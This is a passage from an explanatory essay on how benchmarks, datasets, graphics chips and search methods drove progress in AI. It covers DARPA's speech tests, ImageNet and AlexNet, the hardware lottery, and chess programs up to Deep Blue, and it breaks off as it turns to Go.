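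A conference rejected their first results in 1988. The reviewer wrote that Warren Weaver had proposed a statistical approach in 1949, that experts had universally recognised it as mistaken by 1950, and that "the crude force of computers is not science". As with backpropagation, research culture had helped keep a method out of use while the technical obstacles were shrinking, and people from outside translation revived it. Li adds that statistical translation offended researchers more than statistical speech recognition had, because translation could not be presented as an acoustics problem.

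### How DARPA's tests worked

Each group in the 1970s could choose its own task, which made results hard to compare. ARPA's contractors measured a task's difficulty by its *branching factor*, the average number of words that could come next. Jelinek's group preferred *perplexity*, which takes account of how likely each word is:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

and p is the probability of each possible next word. With four equally likely words, both measures give 4. If one of the four comes next 97 percent of the time and the others 1 percent each, the branching factor is still 4, but the perplexity is only about 1.2. A program could look impressive on the second task and be of little use on the first.

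DARPA's solution was to give everyone the same task. Koch and Peterson attribute the plan to Allen Sears, a programme manager who in 1985 had a small budget and wanted to see immediately what it bought. Charles Wayne, newly arrived from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. The task was to transcribe questions about a naval database, such as "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" Contestants received the same recordings for training, then ran their programs on new ones. Scoring was automatic, and contestants had to share their methods.

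The usual score in speech recognition is the *word error rate*,

(S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of words that the program substitutes, leaves out and inserts, and N is the number of words the speaker said. If a program turns the question about Galveston into "How many ships are in Galveston third", it has substituted one word and left out another. The speaker said eight words, so the error rate is 2/8, or 25 percent.

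Hidden test recordings prevent a program from succeeding by memorising the answers, as the 1954 translation demonstration had effectively done. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together are enough for a score to predict performance on new examples of the same kind. The test data must be independent of the program, randomly sampled from the cases of interest, and sufficiently numerous. For example, if a program gets 10 percent of 1,000 independent items wrong, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a rival that leads by half a point may have been lucky.

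The contest had only two entrants in 1987, and a statistical system from BBN narrowly beat one from Carnegie Mellon that Koch and Peterson describe as rule-based. The result could have been a fluke, so DARPA invited five more teams the next year, and the statistical method won decisively. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had previously dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The two sides had to accept the contest's error count, but they didn't have to agree on a theory of language.

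It also changed minds. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, the computer scientist Bob Moore recalls hearing Jelinek speak in 1984 and being sure that his approach could not be useful. Moore began to change his mind about five years later, when he met Jelinek regularly at DARPA's meetings.

Liberman, a linguist who took part in these programmes, thinks DARPA at first wanted mainly to reassure people who shared Pierce's suspicions. Many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But newcomers could enter the field more easily because DARPA supplied the task and the data. Steady small gains also gave officials a reason to keep funding the research before there was a product to sell. In his view, many small improvements eventually made speech recognition and translation usable without a major breakthrough.

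The tests grew harder as the programs improved. *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, 1992) describes a move from naval questions and air travel enquiries to a much larger vocabulary drawn from the *Wall Street Journal*. On broadcast news, the lowest error rate fell from 27 percent in a 1995 pilot to 13.5 percent in 1998, though the two tests used different recordings.

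Other researchers had developed the method before DARPA adopted it. Bill Highleyman outlined many of its principles in a 1959 thesis on handwriting recognition and mailed his data to other researchers. Jelinek's group compared programs on fixed data throughout the 1970s. In 1987 Jelinek persuaded DARPA to support a shared collection of language data, which became the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. He wanted a university to hold it because owners of text would have charged IBM too much. DARPA contributed the authority to make rival groups use the same test and the money that gave them a reason to take part.

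### Did giving up autonomy cause the progress?

Koch and Peterson base their larger argument on 45 interviews with researchers, officials and executives, on archives, and on a computer analysis of 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. They searched the papers for keywords belonging to five approaches to AI, then estimated how the rate of publication on each had changed. They divide the history into three periods:

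| Period | Who set the direction | How researchers judged progress |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic AI, 1956–1987 | A few leading researchers, with generous government grants | Theories, demonstrations and personal reputation |
| Benchmarking, 1987–2011 | Government sponsors, and increasingly companies | Accuracy on shared tests, alongside theory and peer review |
| Deep learning, 2012–2021 | Large technology companies | Accuracy on shared tests above all |

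In the first period, sponsors let researchers choose their own problems, and the researchers could not agree on what counted as a solution. Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered expert systems, recalled that DARPA's staff found his Stanford group's military justifications so poor that they wrote their own and attached them to the proposals. The group never saw the text. An official need stated in an early grant document may therefore not have driven the research, since an official may have added it after the researchers had decided what to do.

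Koch and Peterson conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress after researchers gave up this autonomy, and largely because they did. Sponsors chose practical tasks and a single measure of success, so researchers could stop arguing about the nature of intelligence and find out which program made fewer mistakes.

Their evidence is stronger on how the field came to judge work than on what caused the progress. The analysis of papers begins six years after the first contest, so it has no earlier period to compare, and it counts publications without measuring how well anything worked. Computers and digital text were also improving quickly throughout the second period. The winning methods did not come mainly from sponsors' orders either, since the Bakers, at a university, and Jelinek's group, at IBM, were both using hidden Markov models in the 1970s, before DARPA had a contest. The tests are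 a much better explanation of why other researchers adopted the models so quickly.

Koch and Peterson also blame benchmarks for making AI narrower. If a paper needs a record score to attract attention, the safest course is to slightly improve the current best program. In their data, publications on neural networks with many layers rose sharply from 2013, while those on rival approaches stayed roughly level even though the field was growing fast. Yet for most of the 1990s and 2000s, researchers pursued many methods while using the same kind of tests, including decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models. The field narrowed when one method could make better use of larger datasets and graphics chips. Their revised account, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, accordingly describes benchmarking and deep learning as reinforcing each other.

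Li makes a different complaint, that statistical language programs prospered partly because they were "the type of systems that could be tested most effectively". The complaint has some merit, because word error rate doesn't measure the quality of a system's theory of grammar. But that was true for the statistical systems too, and the rule-based system in 1987 had the same chance to transcribe the words correctly.

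Whoever chooses the test has considerable influence over what researchers do. According to an interview on AIhub, about a dozen institutions created the datasets behind at least half of all dataset use in machine learning. The purpose of a test can change too. DARPA did not present its naval questions as a broad test of knowledge or reasoning. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) finds that many prominent benchmarks are presented that way but mostly contain questions in science and mathematics, and argues that they are now used more for marketing than for measurement.

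### What researchers said they valued

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues examined this research culture more directly in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021). They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and marked every value the authors praised in more than 3,500 sentences. They found 59 values. Performance appeared in 96 percent of the papers, generalisation to new cases in 89 percent, building on past work in 88 percent, quantitative evidence in 85 percent, efficiency in 84 percent and novelty in 77 percent.

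Sixty-eight percent of the papers mentioned no societal need, another 17 percent mentioned one without explaining how the work related to it, and only 4 percent made a rigorous case for the connection. If data backlogs in other organisations drove this work, its most influential authors hardly ever said so. They usually wrote about technical problems that other researchers already recognised.

These statements come from short papers written to please reviewers, so they are better evidence of what the community rewarded than of why anyone chose a career in it. They also complicate Koch and Peterson's picture of a field with a single value, because efficiency and novelty appear in them nearly as often as performance. But an author risks nothing by praising efficiency, whereas a low benchmark score may keep a paper from being published.

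Over the same decade, the share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24 to 55 percent. Including those linked through funding, 79 percent of the later papers had ties to companies and 81 percent had ties to universities. Commercial demand could therefore shape the research even when authors described their aims as purely technical.

### From analysts' documents to the text of the web

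Intelligence analysts had more reports and news stories than they could read, and this backlog did motivate some of the shared tests. Liberman notes that DARPA extended its method to finding documents and extracting facts from them. The Navy started the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) in 1987. DARPA and the intelligence agencies launched a larger programme, TIPSTER, in 1991, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began the Text Retrieval Conferences (TREC) as part of it in 1992.

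In a typical MUC task, a program read news stories about terrorist attacks and filled in a form giving the place, the attackers and the target. The organisers measured *recall*, the share of the required facts that the program found, and *precision*, the share of its answers that were correct. If a story contains ten such facts and a program gives eight answers, six of them right, its recall is 60 percent and its precision 75 percent. An analyst who fears missing an attack wants high recall, while one with no time to check errors wants high precision.

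TREC's organisers gave every team the same several hundred thousand documents and the same search requests. Nobody could read the whole collection, so NIST pooled the documents that each program ranked highest and asked people to judge only those. Search quality roughly doubled in about six years. The MUC programs became almost as good as people at picking out names, but their combined score for recall and precision at extracting whole events stayed at about 60 percent or below.

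Organisations with too much text paid for this research and chose the tasks, which fits both explanations. But the agencies wanted both search and event extraction, so demand alone does not easily explain why search improved so much more. As with the CIA's film, people first had to supply the right answers, here by filling in MUC's forms by hand.

Predicting the next word needs no such forms, because the text already contains the answer. The web made enormous amounts of digital text available, ending the shortage IBM had faced. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google used up to two trillion words to build the part of a translation system that estimates P(E), the probability of the English sentence. Their models contained up to 300 billion word sequences.

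With so much text, they could replace careful estimates with a much cruder rule called "stupid backoff". If a sequence occurred in the text, the program used its frequency. If not, it dropped the earliest word, looked up the shorter sequence and multiplied the result by 0.4. In "sign the waiver", the frequency of "waiver" after "the" was 0.001, so the score would be 0.0004. The scores no longer add up to 1 as probabilities should, but the rule takes little computation to apply across many computers. As the amount of text grew, translations made with it came close in quality to those made with the best standard method.

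Jelinek's group had been counting trigrams for almost thirty years when the web supplied the text they had lacked. Better translations followed quickly. Google had collected the pages to help people search them, and its search business had already paid for the computers that could count the words.

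## ImageNet and AlexNet, 2006–2012

The web also filled up with photographs, but computers could not learn from them as easily as from text, because photographs seldom come with reliable descriptions of what they show. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network, later called AlexNet, on 1.2 million photographs that people had labelled. It made far fewer mistakes than any rival in that year's ImageNet contest, and its success led much of the field to give up other methods. AlexNet depended on the labelled photographs, on chips built for video games, and on a type of network that Yann LeCun had used to read postcodes in 1989, all of which came from people with quite different aims.

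### Labelling the photographs

Fei-Fei Li became an assistant professor at Princeton in January 2007. As a student she had assembled 9,000 images in 101 categories and noticed that programs recognised objects better after training on larger and more varied collections. According to Understanding AI, she became obsessed with human-vision researcher Irving Biederman's estimate that an average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object. She decided to build a collection on a similar scale.

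Li took her list of objects from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The psychologist George Miller started it in 1985 because he thought the mind stores words in a network of related meanings. Li learned about it from the linguist Christiane Fellbaum, who had worked on it for 20 years and had the office next door (Schwarz, 2025, *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*).

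Few of Li's colleagues thought the project was a good idea. One mentor told her she had taken it "way too far". Most researchers were trying to improve their programs, not their data, and doubted that existing programs could use so many images. Olga Russakovsky, who later joined the project, told Schwarz that "prestige comes from building models" and that most people wondered why anyone would find collecting a dataset interesting.

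The labour was a more practical obstacle. In a talk called *Where have we been?*, Li and Deng (2017) showed their early calculation. Jia Deng was the doctoral student who did much of the work. They expected 40,000 categories, with 10,000 possible images for each and about three people to check every image. At two images a second, this comes to

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600 million seconds,

or about 19 years of work without a break. Li's memoir puts the estimate at 18 years. They needed so many candidates because only about a tenth of the pictures that a search engine returned for a word actually showed the right thing.

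The team first hired Princeton undergraduates, who were too slow. It then considered letting a program choose the images, but the collection could then be no better than the best programs of the time, which it was supposed to improve. The team finally used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Some 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked the images over about two years.

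These workers made mistakes and disagreed, especially about fine distinctions. For each category in *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) first asked at least ten people about a sample of images and calculated how likely a label was to be correct for a given set of votes. An image with two votes in favour and none against was 97 percent likely to show a cat if the category was "cat", but only 83 percent likely to show a Burmese cat if the category was "Burmese cat". A third vote in favour raised the Burmese cat figure to 90 percent. The team therefore collected votes until an image passed a set level of confidence, which took more votes in the harder categories. In a check of 80 categories, an average of 99.7 percent of the images were correct.

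Money was short throughout. Li wrote that her laboratory spent the two years "on the knife-edge of our finances", and she has said that all her federal grant applications for the project failed. Grants from Microsoft and Google supported her, according to the 2009 paper. Both companies ran search engines and had far more pictures than they could sort.

### Did a backlog of photographs cause ImageNet?

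Deng and colleagues open their paper with the "enormous explosion of data" on the internet, including more than 3 billion photographs on Flickr, and write that nobody yet knew how to organise or use it. They mention better image search among the likely benefits. Kai Li, a senior Princeton professor who supported the project when few others did, was already working on tools for searching images.

Fei-Fei Li later ranked her motives differently. Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, agree that the growth of digital photography had created a demand for programs that could catalogue and search pictures. But they give "an even deeper reason", the remarkable human ability to recognise objects, which neuroscientists had linked to specialised regions of the brain. They also point out that a child has seen about 3,000 kinds of object by the age of six, while the most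 popular image collection for training computers at the time had 20.

Evidence from the time is usually better than a recollection thirteen years later, but the opening of a paper is also meant to persuade reviewers that the work is useful. The design of ImageNet supports Li's later account. Li began with an estimate of how many things a person can recognise, whereas a search company would probably have begun with the things its customers looked for most often. She took her categories, including 147 for dogs, from a theory of how the mind stores words.

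Deng told Schwarz that many computer scientists were then studying the web's data to index and retrieve it, and that using data to build AI was "a very bold hypothesis". If the backlog of unsorted photographs had been the main cause, those scientists would have been more likely to build ImageNet. The photographs mattered mostly as raw material, since even someone curious about human vision could not have downloaded millions of pictures of ordinary objects in the 1990s.

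### Chips for video games

A computer's central processing unit (CPU) is good at carrying out complicated instructions one after another. A graphics processing unit (GPU) contains hundreds of simpler processors that work at the same time. Games need this because they redraw a whole scene many times a second, and different processors can draw different parts of it.

Training a convolutional network is a similar job. Each unit in AlexNet's first layer takes a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, multiplies those 363 numbers by 363 connection strengths, and adds up the results. The layer has about 250,000 units, and each can be computed independently of the others. The units also share strengths, as in LeCun's networks, so the chip can reuse about 35,000 numbers for about 90 million multiplications instead of repeatedly fetching new ones from memory.

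Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of an online textbook, estimates the total amount of calculation:

10⁹ × 3 × 2 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The first number is how many multiplications it takes to run the network on one image. Working backwards through the network to correct it takes twice as much computation as running it, so the two steps together account for the 3. Each multiplication comes with an addition, which accounts for the 2. The team showed the network each of 1.2 million images about 90 times.

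Each of the two graphics cards could perform about 1.6 trillion operations a second, compared with 0.2 trillion for a good CPU of the time. At full speed, training would have taken the two cards a little over two days and the CPU about 37. No chip runs at full speed all the time, and the training took five to six days. If the CPU had fallen short of its top speed by the same proportion, training on it would have taken nearly three months.

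Understanding AI describes the cards as "hundreds of times faster" than a CPU, but on these figures the pair was about 16 times faster. A patient team could have trained one such network without them, but it would have struggled to train dozens of versions to find out which design worked. The details of AlexNet's design came from that kind of trial and error.

Gamers had paid for most of the development of these chips, but programmers also needed a convenient way to use them for other things. Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, announced one, called CUDA, in 2006. It lets a programmer write a short program that many of the chip's processors run at once on different numbers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped scientists would use it to simulate the weather or look for oil, and was not thinking specifically about neural networks.

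Investors saw little demand for CUDA. Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70 percent by the end of 2008, although the financial crisis also hurt other companies. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. This is close to the reverse of demand pull, since Huang spent heavily on a product that customers had not asked for. He also wasn't trying to solve a problem that AI researchers had brought to him. When Geoffrey Hinton, the head of the Toronto group, asked Nvidia for a free card and said he had just advised a thousand researchers to buy them, the company refused.

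CUDA made the work easier but may not have been essential. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) cites researchers who ran neural networks on graphics chips in 2004 and 2006, before CUDA was available.

### Hinton and the Canadian programme

Hinton helped popularise backpropagation in 1986 and kept working on neural networks after they went out of fashion. He had held posts at four research institutions in ten years before settling in Toronto in 1987. By 2008, Princeton students were learning about neural networks as something of a backwater, in the same building where Li's team was labelling photographs.

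In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which brings together scientists from different universities to work on long-term questions, began to support a programme on neural networks under Hinton's direction. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, took part. The programme gave researchers with an unpopular interest a reason to meet and some money for students. It was much smaller than Strategic Computing, and CIFAR had no practical problem of its own to solve, such as a backlog of pictures.

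CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, is named after the institute. Alex Krizhevsky, one of Hinton's students, described it in his 2009 master's thesis and later used it to test parts of AlexNet. Hinton's group might have survived without the institute, since he had a university post and other grants. But the programme is a good example of curiosity and modest funding sustaining research on a method until the technical conditions improved.

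### What was new in AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Hinton and another student, Ilya Sutskever, built a network with five convolutional layers followed by three in which each unit receives signals from every unit in the previous layer. It had 60 million adjustable numbers, a thousand times as many as LeCun's LeNet-5, and its size created problems that a small network did not have.

One problem was slow training. Older networks used units whose output levels off as the input grows. For the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an input of 6 gives an output of 0.9975 and a slope of only about 0.0025. Backpropagation multiplies each correction by that slope, so a unit with a large input hardly learns. AlexNet used a simpler function,

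f(x) = max(0, x),

which gives 0 for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged. Its slope is 1 for every positive input. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that a small test network with these units reached a given error rate six times faster than one with a traditional function. This suggests that a change in one line of mathematics saved almost as much time as replacing a CPU with a graphics card, although the gain varied from one network to another.

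The network could also memorise its training images without learning to recognise new ones. Choosing one label out of 1,000 supplies about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits, which is not much for setting the network's 60 million numbers. The team created more training examples by cutting slightly smaller patches from different positions in each image and adding their mirror images. They also used *dropout*, a technique recently developed by Hinton's group, which randomly switches off half the units in certain layers for each training image so that units can't rely on particular other units. Dropout roughly doubled the training time, but without it the network memorised too much.

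AlexNet was too big for one graphics card, which had only 3 gigabytes of memory. Krizhevsky put half the network on each of two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards and let the halves exchange results only at certain layers.

The contest used *top-5 error*, the share of photographs for which the correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. This is fairer than counting only the first guess, because a photograph may contain several objects and has only one official label. The results for 2012 were:

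| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Best rival, a combination of older methods | 26.2% |
| One AlexNet network | 18.2% |
| Average of five similar networks | 16.4% |
| Average of seven, two of them first trained on all 15 million ImageNet images | 15.3% |

The 15.3 percent error rate depended partly on extra images and on combining several networks, but a single network trained only on the contest's images would still have won by 8 points. The second card was not decisive either, since a version trained on one card, with half as many filters in each convolutional layer, had an error rate only 1.2 points higher in the team's tests.

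Labelled images were not enough by themselves. The contestants of 2010 and 2011 had them too, and the winners used *support vector machines*, a method that separates categories by finding the widest possible gap between their examples. The best error rate fell only from about 28 percent in 2010 to 26 percent in 2011, and Li began to wonder whether she had lost her bet. She had correctly identified labelled images as the missing component before the dataset existed, but had not expected neural networks to be the method that used them.

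### Had others already done it?

Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group, at the Dalle Molle Institute in Switzerland, were training convolutional networks on graphics chips before AlexNet. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, count four computer vision contests, including one for recognising traffic signs, that the group won between May 2011 and September 2012, all before the ImageNet result. Hooker credits one of Cireşan's networks with raising scores on ImageNet in 2011, but Dotan and Milli say nobody entered a network with many layers in the ImageNet contest until 2012.

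The Swiss results are strong evidence that combining convolutional networks with graphics chips did not depend on Hinton's group or on Li's photographs. They are weaker evidence that two groups would have arrived at AlexNet independently, because the Toronto team knew and cited the Swiss work, and described its own division of the network between two cards as somewhat similar to one of Cireşan's designs. Both groups also bought their chips from the same industry and used ideas that LeCun had published.

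In 2009 Hinton's group used CUDA to train a neural network to recognise speech, and the quality of the results surprised him. This was not an independent discovery, since the same people were involved, but the task and the data were different. Speech researchers already had transcribed recordings, many made for shared tests, so they did not need to wait for ImageNet. Once graphics chips were available, neural networks began to do well wherever somebody had already labelled enough examples, which is what the technical explanation predicts.

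Most researchers changed their minds about neural networks only in 2012, partly because of the size of the test. The ImageNet contest had 1,000 categories and more than a million images, compared with 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images in the better-established PASCAL contest, so a victory there was harder to dismiss. AlexNet also won by an unusually large margin over entrants who had trained on the same photographs. Li's contest helped win researchers over to neural networks, as DARPA's had earlier helped win them over to statistical speech recognition.

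### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the available computers and software, "not because the idea is superior." She calls this winning the *hardware lottery*, which on her account neural networks lost for decades. An ordinary CPU passes data to and from memory through a single channel, so it is poorly suited to multiplying large tables of numbers. In the 1980s Hinton and others had argued that neural networks would need many processors working at once, but the experimental computers of that period either suited logic programs better or found too few buyers. By the estimate Hooker cites, a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two or three years to develop. Nobody could keep paying for new versions without a consumer market, which video games later supplied by accident.

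She compares two projects from the years when researchers were switching to graphics chips. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four graphics chips.

The argument is convincing about timing. Krizhevsky's two cards were sixteen times faster than ordinary CPUs, which would have needed about eight years to catch up if their speed had doubled every two years. This is only a rough guess at how much time gamers saved AI researchers, and a company with thousands of CPUs could have started much sooner. But it suggests that graphics chips made the result possible earlier, rather than making an otherwise impossible method work.

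It is harder to say whether neural networks won only because of the chips. Hooker admits that nobody can easily test whether a losing idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her best example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on graphics chips, so few people can afford to test a large one. Nobody has shown that it would beat a conventional network.

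*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls the lottery double-edged because it also sped up progress by concentrating effort on ideas that researchers could test immediately, as happened with AlexNet. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies to Hooker that researchers can also influence chips. They have done so since 2012. Existing chips suited neural networks by luck, but chip companies have since designed products for them because so many customers want to train them. In Hughes's terms, the technology had acquired momentum.

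### A choice of values

Dotan and Milli argue that neural networks won the contest partly because its conditions suited them. Some other methods work better with a few thousand examples and an ordinary computer, and neural networks outperform them only when data and computing power are plentiful. A test with a million images and no limit on computing therefore favours neural networks. A hospital with 500 scans of a rare disease might reasonably prefer a different test, and so might someone who cares about electricity use, privacy or being able to explain a decision. On this view, researchers who used ImageNet to measure progress were also deciding, often without noticing, that these concerns mattered less than accuracy.

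Accuracy was not the only possible goal, but Li did not design the contest to suit neural networks, and rival methods won it twice. Researchers made the value judgment mainly afterwards, when they treated success on ImageNet as a guide to what to do in other areas. Although the contest rewarded computing power, three people at a university won it with two gaming graphics cards. Large companies gained their advantage later, when the networks had grown.

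The full ImageNet collection was larger than AlexNet required, and its size reflected a belief that more data was better. *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (Hanna, Amironesei and Nicole, 2021) argues that the project treated accumulating data as good in itself and hid the work of the people who labelled it. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) found that the dataset's categories for people included insults inherited from WordNet, and that the people in the pictures had not consented to their use. In 2021 the organisers cut the 2,832 categories of people to 158. They could have left out most of the original categories from the start without harming the contest, whose 1,000 categories included only three kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players.

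### Purpose and accident

Only some of the things AlexNet needed came from people who were trying to make computers see:

| Component | Who supplied it | Their main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | People who put pictures on the web | Sharing them |
| List of categories | Miller and his colleagues | Studying how the mind organises words |
| Labels | Li's team and Mechanical Turk workers | Teaching computers to recognise objects (for Li's team) |
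| Fast chips | Nvidia, paid by gamers | Video games |
| CUDA | Nvidia | Scientific calculation |
| Network design and training | LeCun, Hinton and others | Understanding learning, and reading digits |

Li deliberately ended the shortage of labelled data, against her colleagues' advice, but she depended on a labour market that Amazon had set up for other reasons. The shortage of computing power ended largely by accident. Neural network researchers had recognised it since the 1980s and had tried and failed to build suitable machines, but a much larger industry with no interest in the problem solved it. Hinton's group deliberately dealt with the remaining difficulties, such as slow training and memorisation.

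AlexNet is good evidence that technical bottlenecks held AI back, but poor evidence that each solution in AI led to the next. Researchers had already identified data and computing power as obstacles, and neural networks, an old method, improved dramatically within a few years of their removal. But graphics chips did not come from work on AI problems. Their development depended on money, most of which came from people buying video games.

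### The sale to Google

Companies with large collections of images responded at once. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company with no products so that a larger one could buy it and hire them. Within months Google paid $44 million for it, according to Understanding AI. Hinton worked there for the next decade while keeping his post in Toronto. Google and other companies soon used similar networks to search photographs and group them by what they showed, the practical use Li had described in 2009. The backlog of images had done little to produce the method, but it helps explain why Google wanted the people who understood it.

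Other researchers followed quickly. Entries to the ImageNet contest rose from 35 in 2010 to 172 in 2016, and by 2014 nearly all of them used networks with many layers. Li and Krishna describe a "domino effect" in which deeper networks made fewer mistakes but needed more computing power, which led researchers to look for more efficient designs. From this point the history does resemble Rosenberg's account of high-speed steel, in which each improvement exposed the next weak part. The contest ended in 2017, when the best programs labelled 97.3 percent of the images correctly, compared with about 95 percent for a person.

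LeCun, Bengio and others founded a deep learning conference in 2013, so newcomers did not have to persuade reviewers who had built their careers on older methods. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers over 20 years and found that those with earlier success or in established teams changed direction more slowly. Researchers who stayed closer to their earlier topics published more papers, but after 2012 their work received fewer citations. Hinton had also refused to change direction for decades, so persistence alone does not explain his success.

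## Chess and Go, 1950–2017

AI progressed in chess and Go without a backlog of material that somebody wanted a machine to process. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the best Go players in 2016. Translation, speech and image recognition all involved such material, even where the wish to process it did little to cause the research.

### Why researchers chose chess

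Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, admitted that the problem was "perhaps of no practical importance". He chose chess because its rules and goal are exact, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. He also argued that because people believe playing well takes thought, a good chess program would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking. Shannon worked at Bell Labs, and his list of possible later uses included designing electrical filters and routing telephone calls, so his curiosity had some connection to his employer's business.

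Chess was one of many games with exact rules, and Nathan Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, attributes AI researchers' choice of it largely to the culture around the game. Chess was prestigious, and many early programmers played it. It already had thousands of recorded games in a standard notation, tournaments and numerical ratings, so programmers could show steady improvement at a time when researchers in most other areas of AI could not. The Cold War added rivalry, with matches between American and Soviet programs. Ensmenger's title compares chess to the fruit fly that geneticists study. The comparison dates from 1965, when the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod used it to justify the expensive computer time he was spending on chess.

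### How a computer searches for a move

Shannon's program would look ahead through a branching tree of moves and replies. In a typical position a player has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side leads to about 1,000 positions, and a whole game to about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences. No computer can examine them all. The program therefore stops after a few moves and scores each position it has reached with an *evaluation function*. The main part of Shannon's was

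score = 9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′ + N − N′) + (P − P′),

where the letters stand for the numbers of White's queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, and the marked letters for Black's. He added smaller terms for such things as weak pawns and freedom of movement.

The program then works backwards, assuming that Black will choose the lowest score and White the highest. This procedure is called *minimax*. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves. Black's best replies reduce the score to +1 after the first, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White chooses the first move.

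In the late 1950s several researchers independently found a shortcut called *alpha–beta pruning*. If the program knows that White's first move guarantees +1 and finds a Black reply to the second move worth −7, it can reject the second move without examining Black's other replies. The researchers all faced the same waste of computing time, and their shortcut is a small example of the multiple discovery that the technical explanation predicts.

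Shannon expected a program that examined every move to be slow and weak, and preferred one that followed only promising lines, as people do. But using minimax to search every move was easy to program and worked better as computers got faster, regardless of who had paid for them or why. By the end of the 1960s, this approach dominated computer chess.

### Deep Blue

Feng-hsiung Hsu began building a chess machine at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985, as a one-person student project. By 1988 its successor, Deep Thought, played at grandmaster level. IBM hired Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell the next year to continue the work. Deep Thought lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, soon afterward.

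Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995), in *Deep Blue System Overview*, calculated how much faster a machine would have to be to equal him. Kasparov's rating was about 350 points higher than Deep Thought's, and they allowed another 200 because he had studied its games. Earlier experiments suggested that looking one *ply*, or one player's move, further ahead was worth about 200 points and took six times the speed. The machine therefore needed about three more plies. Deep Thought examined 700,000 positions a second, so the target was

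700,000 × 6 × 6 × 6 ≈ 150 million positions a second.

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. The machine had 480 specially designed chess chips and averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, according to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001). Two years before the win, its engineers had identified the missing component and estimated how much of it they needed, which is unusually good evidence for a technical bottleneck. Looking a few steps further ahead was enough in chess, although Lighthill had been right that a far faster computer could gain only those few steps.

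Speed was only part of the explanation. In 1996 an earlier Deep Blue examined 50 to 100 million positions a second and still lost to Kasparov 4–2. Before the rematch the team more than doubled the number of chips, but spent most of its time on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997) describes how the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played position after position against the machine to find its mistakes. He noticed, for example, that it exchanged pawns too early because it gave a rook no credit for being well placed until the exchange had opened a path for it.

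Kasparov's computer adviser, Frederick Friedel, thought programming mattered more than speed. His own program, Fritz, had about a thousandth of Deep Blue's power but chose 80 percent of the same moves within a minute or so. But it needed six or eight hours to find most of the rest of Deep Blue's moves, which suggests that speed also mattered a good deal.

### Why IBM paid

Three weeks after the 1996 match, the project's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, told Horgan, in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, that IBM wanted to learn how to use parallel processors on complex problems. "This chess project is not AI," he said. But after the rematch, a member of IBM's public relations agency said in PR News' *Deep Blue Publicity Roll to Continue?* that IBM had done it mainly because it expected so much public interest. She had a professional reason to stress publicity, but the spending supports her account.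 According to Business Standard, IBM spent about $5 million on staging the match, which an experiment in parallel processing did not require. The Irish Times' *IBM savours Deep Blue win* reported that IBM's shares reached a record price after the victory.

Both reasons concerned selling computers, not a demand for chess moves. IBM's money mainly made a computer's victory over a world champion come sooner. Without it, a computer would probably still have won within about a decade, using processors whose development other customers had paid for. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a descendant of Friedel's program, beat the next undisputed champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on a personal computer.

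### Why the method failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround more territory than the opponent. The first player can choose any of 361 points, and about 260 are still open after 100 moves. From there, the players can play their next two moves each in about 4.6 billion ways, compared with about 800,000 in chess.

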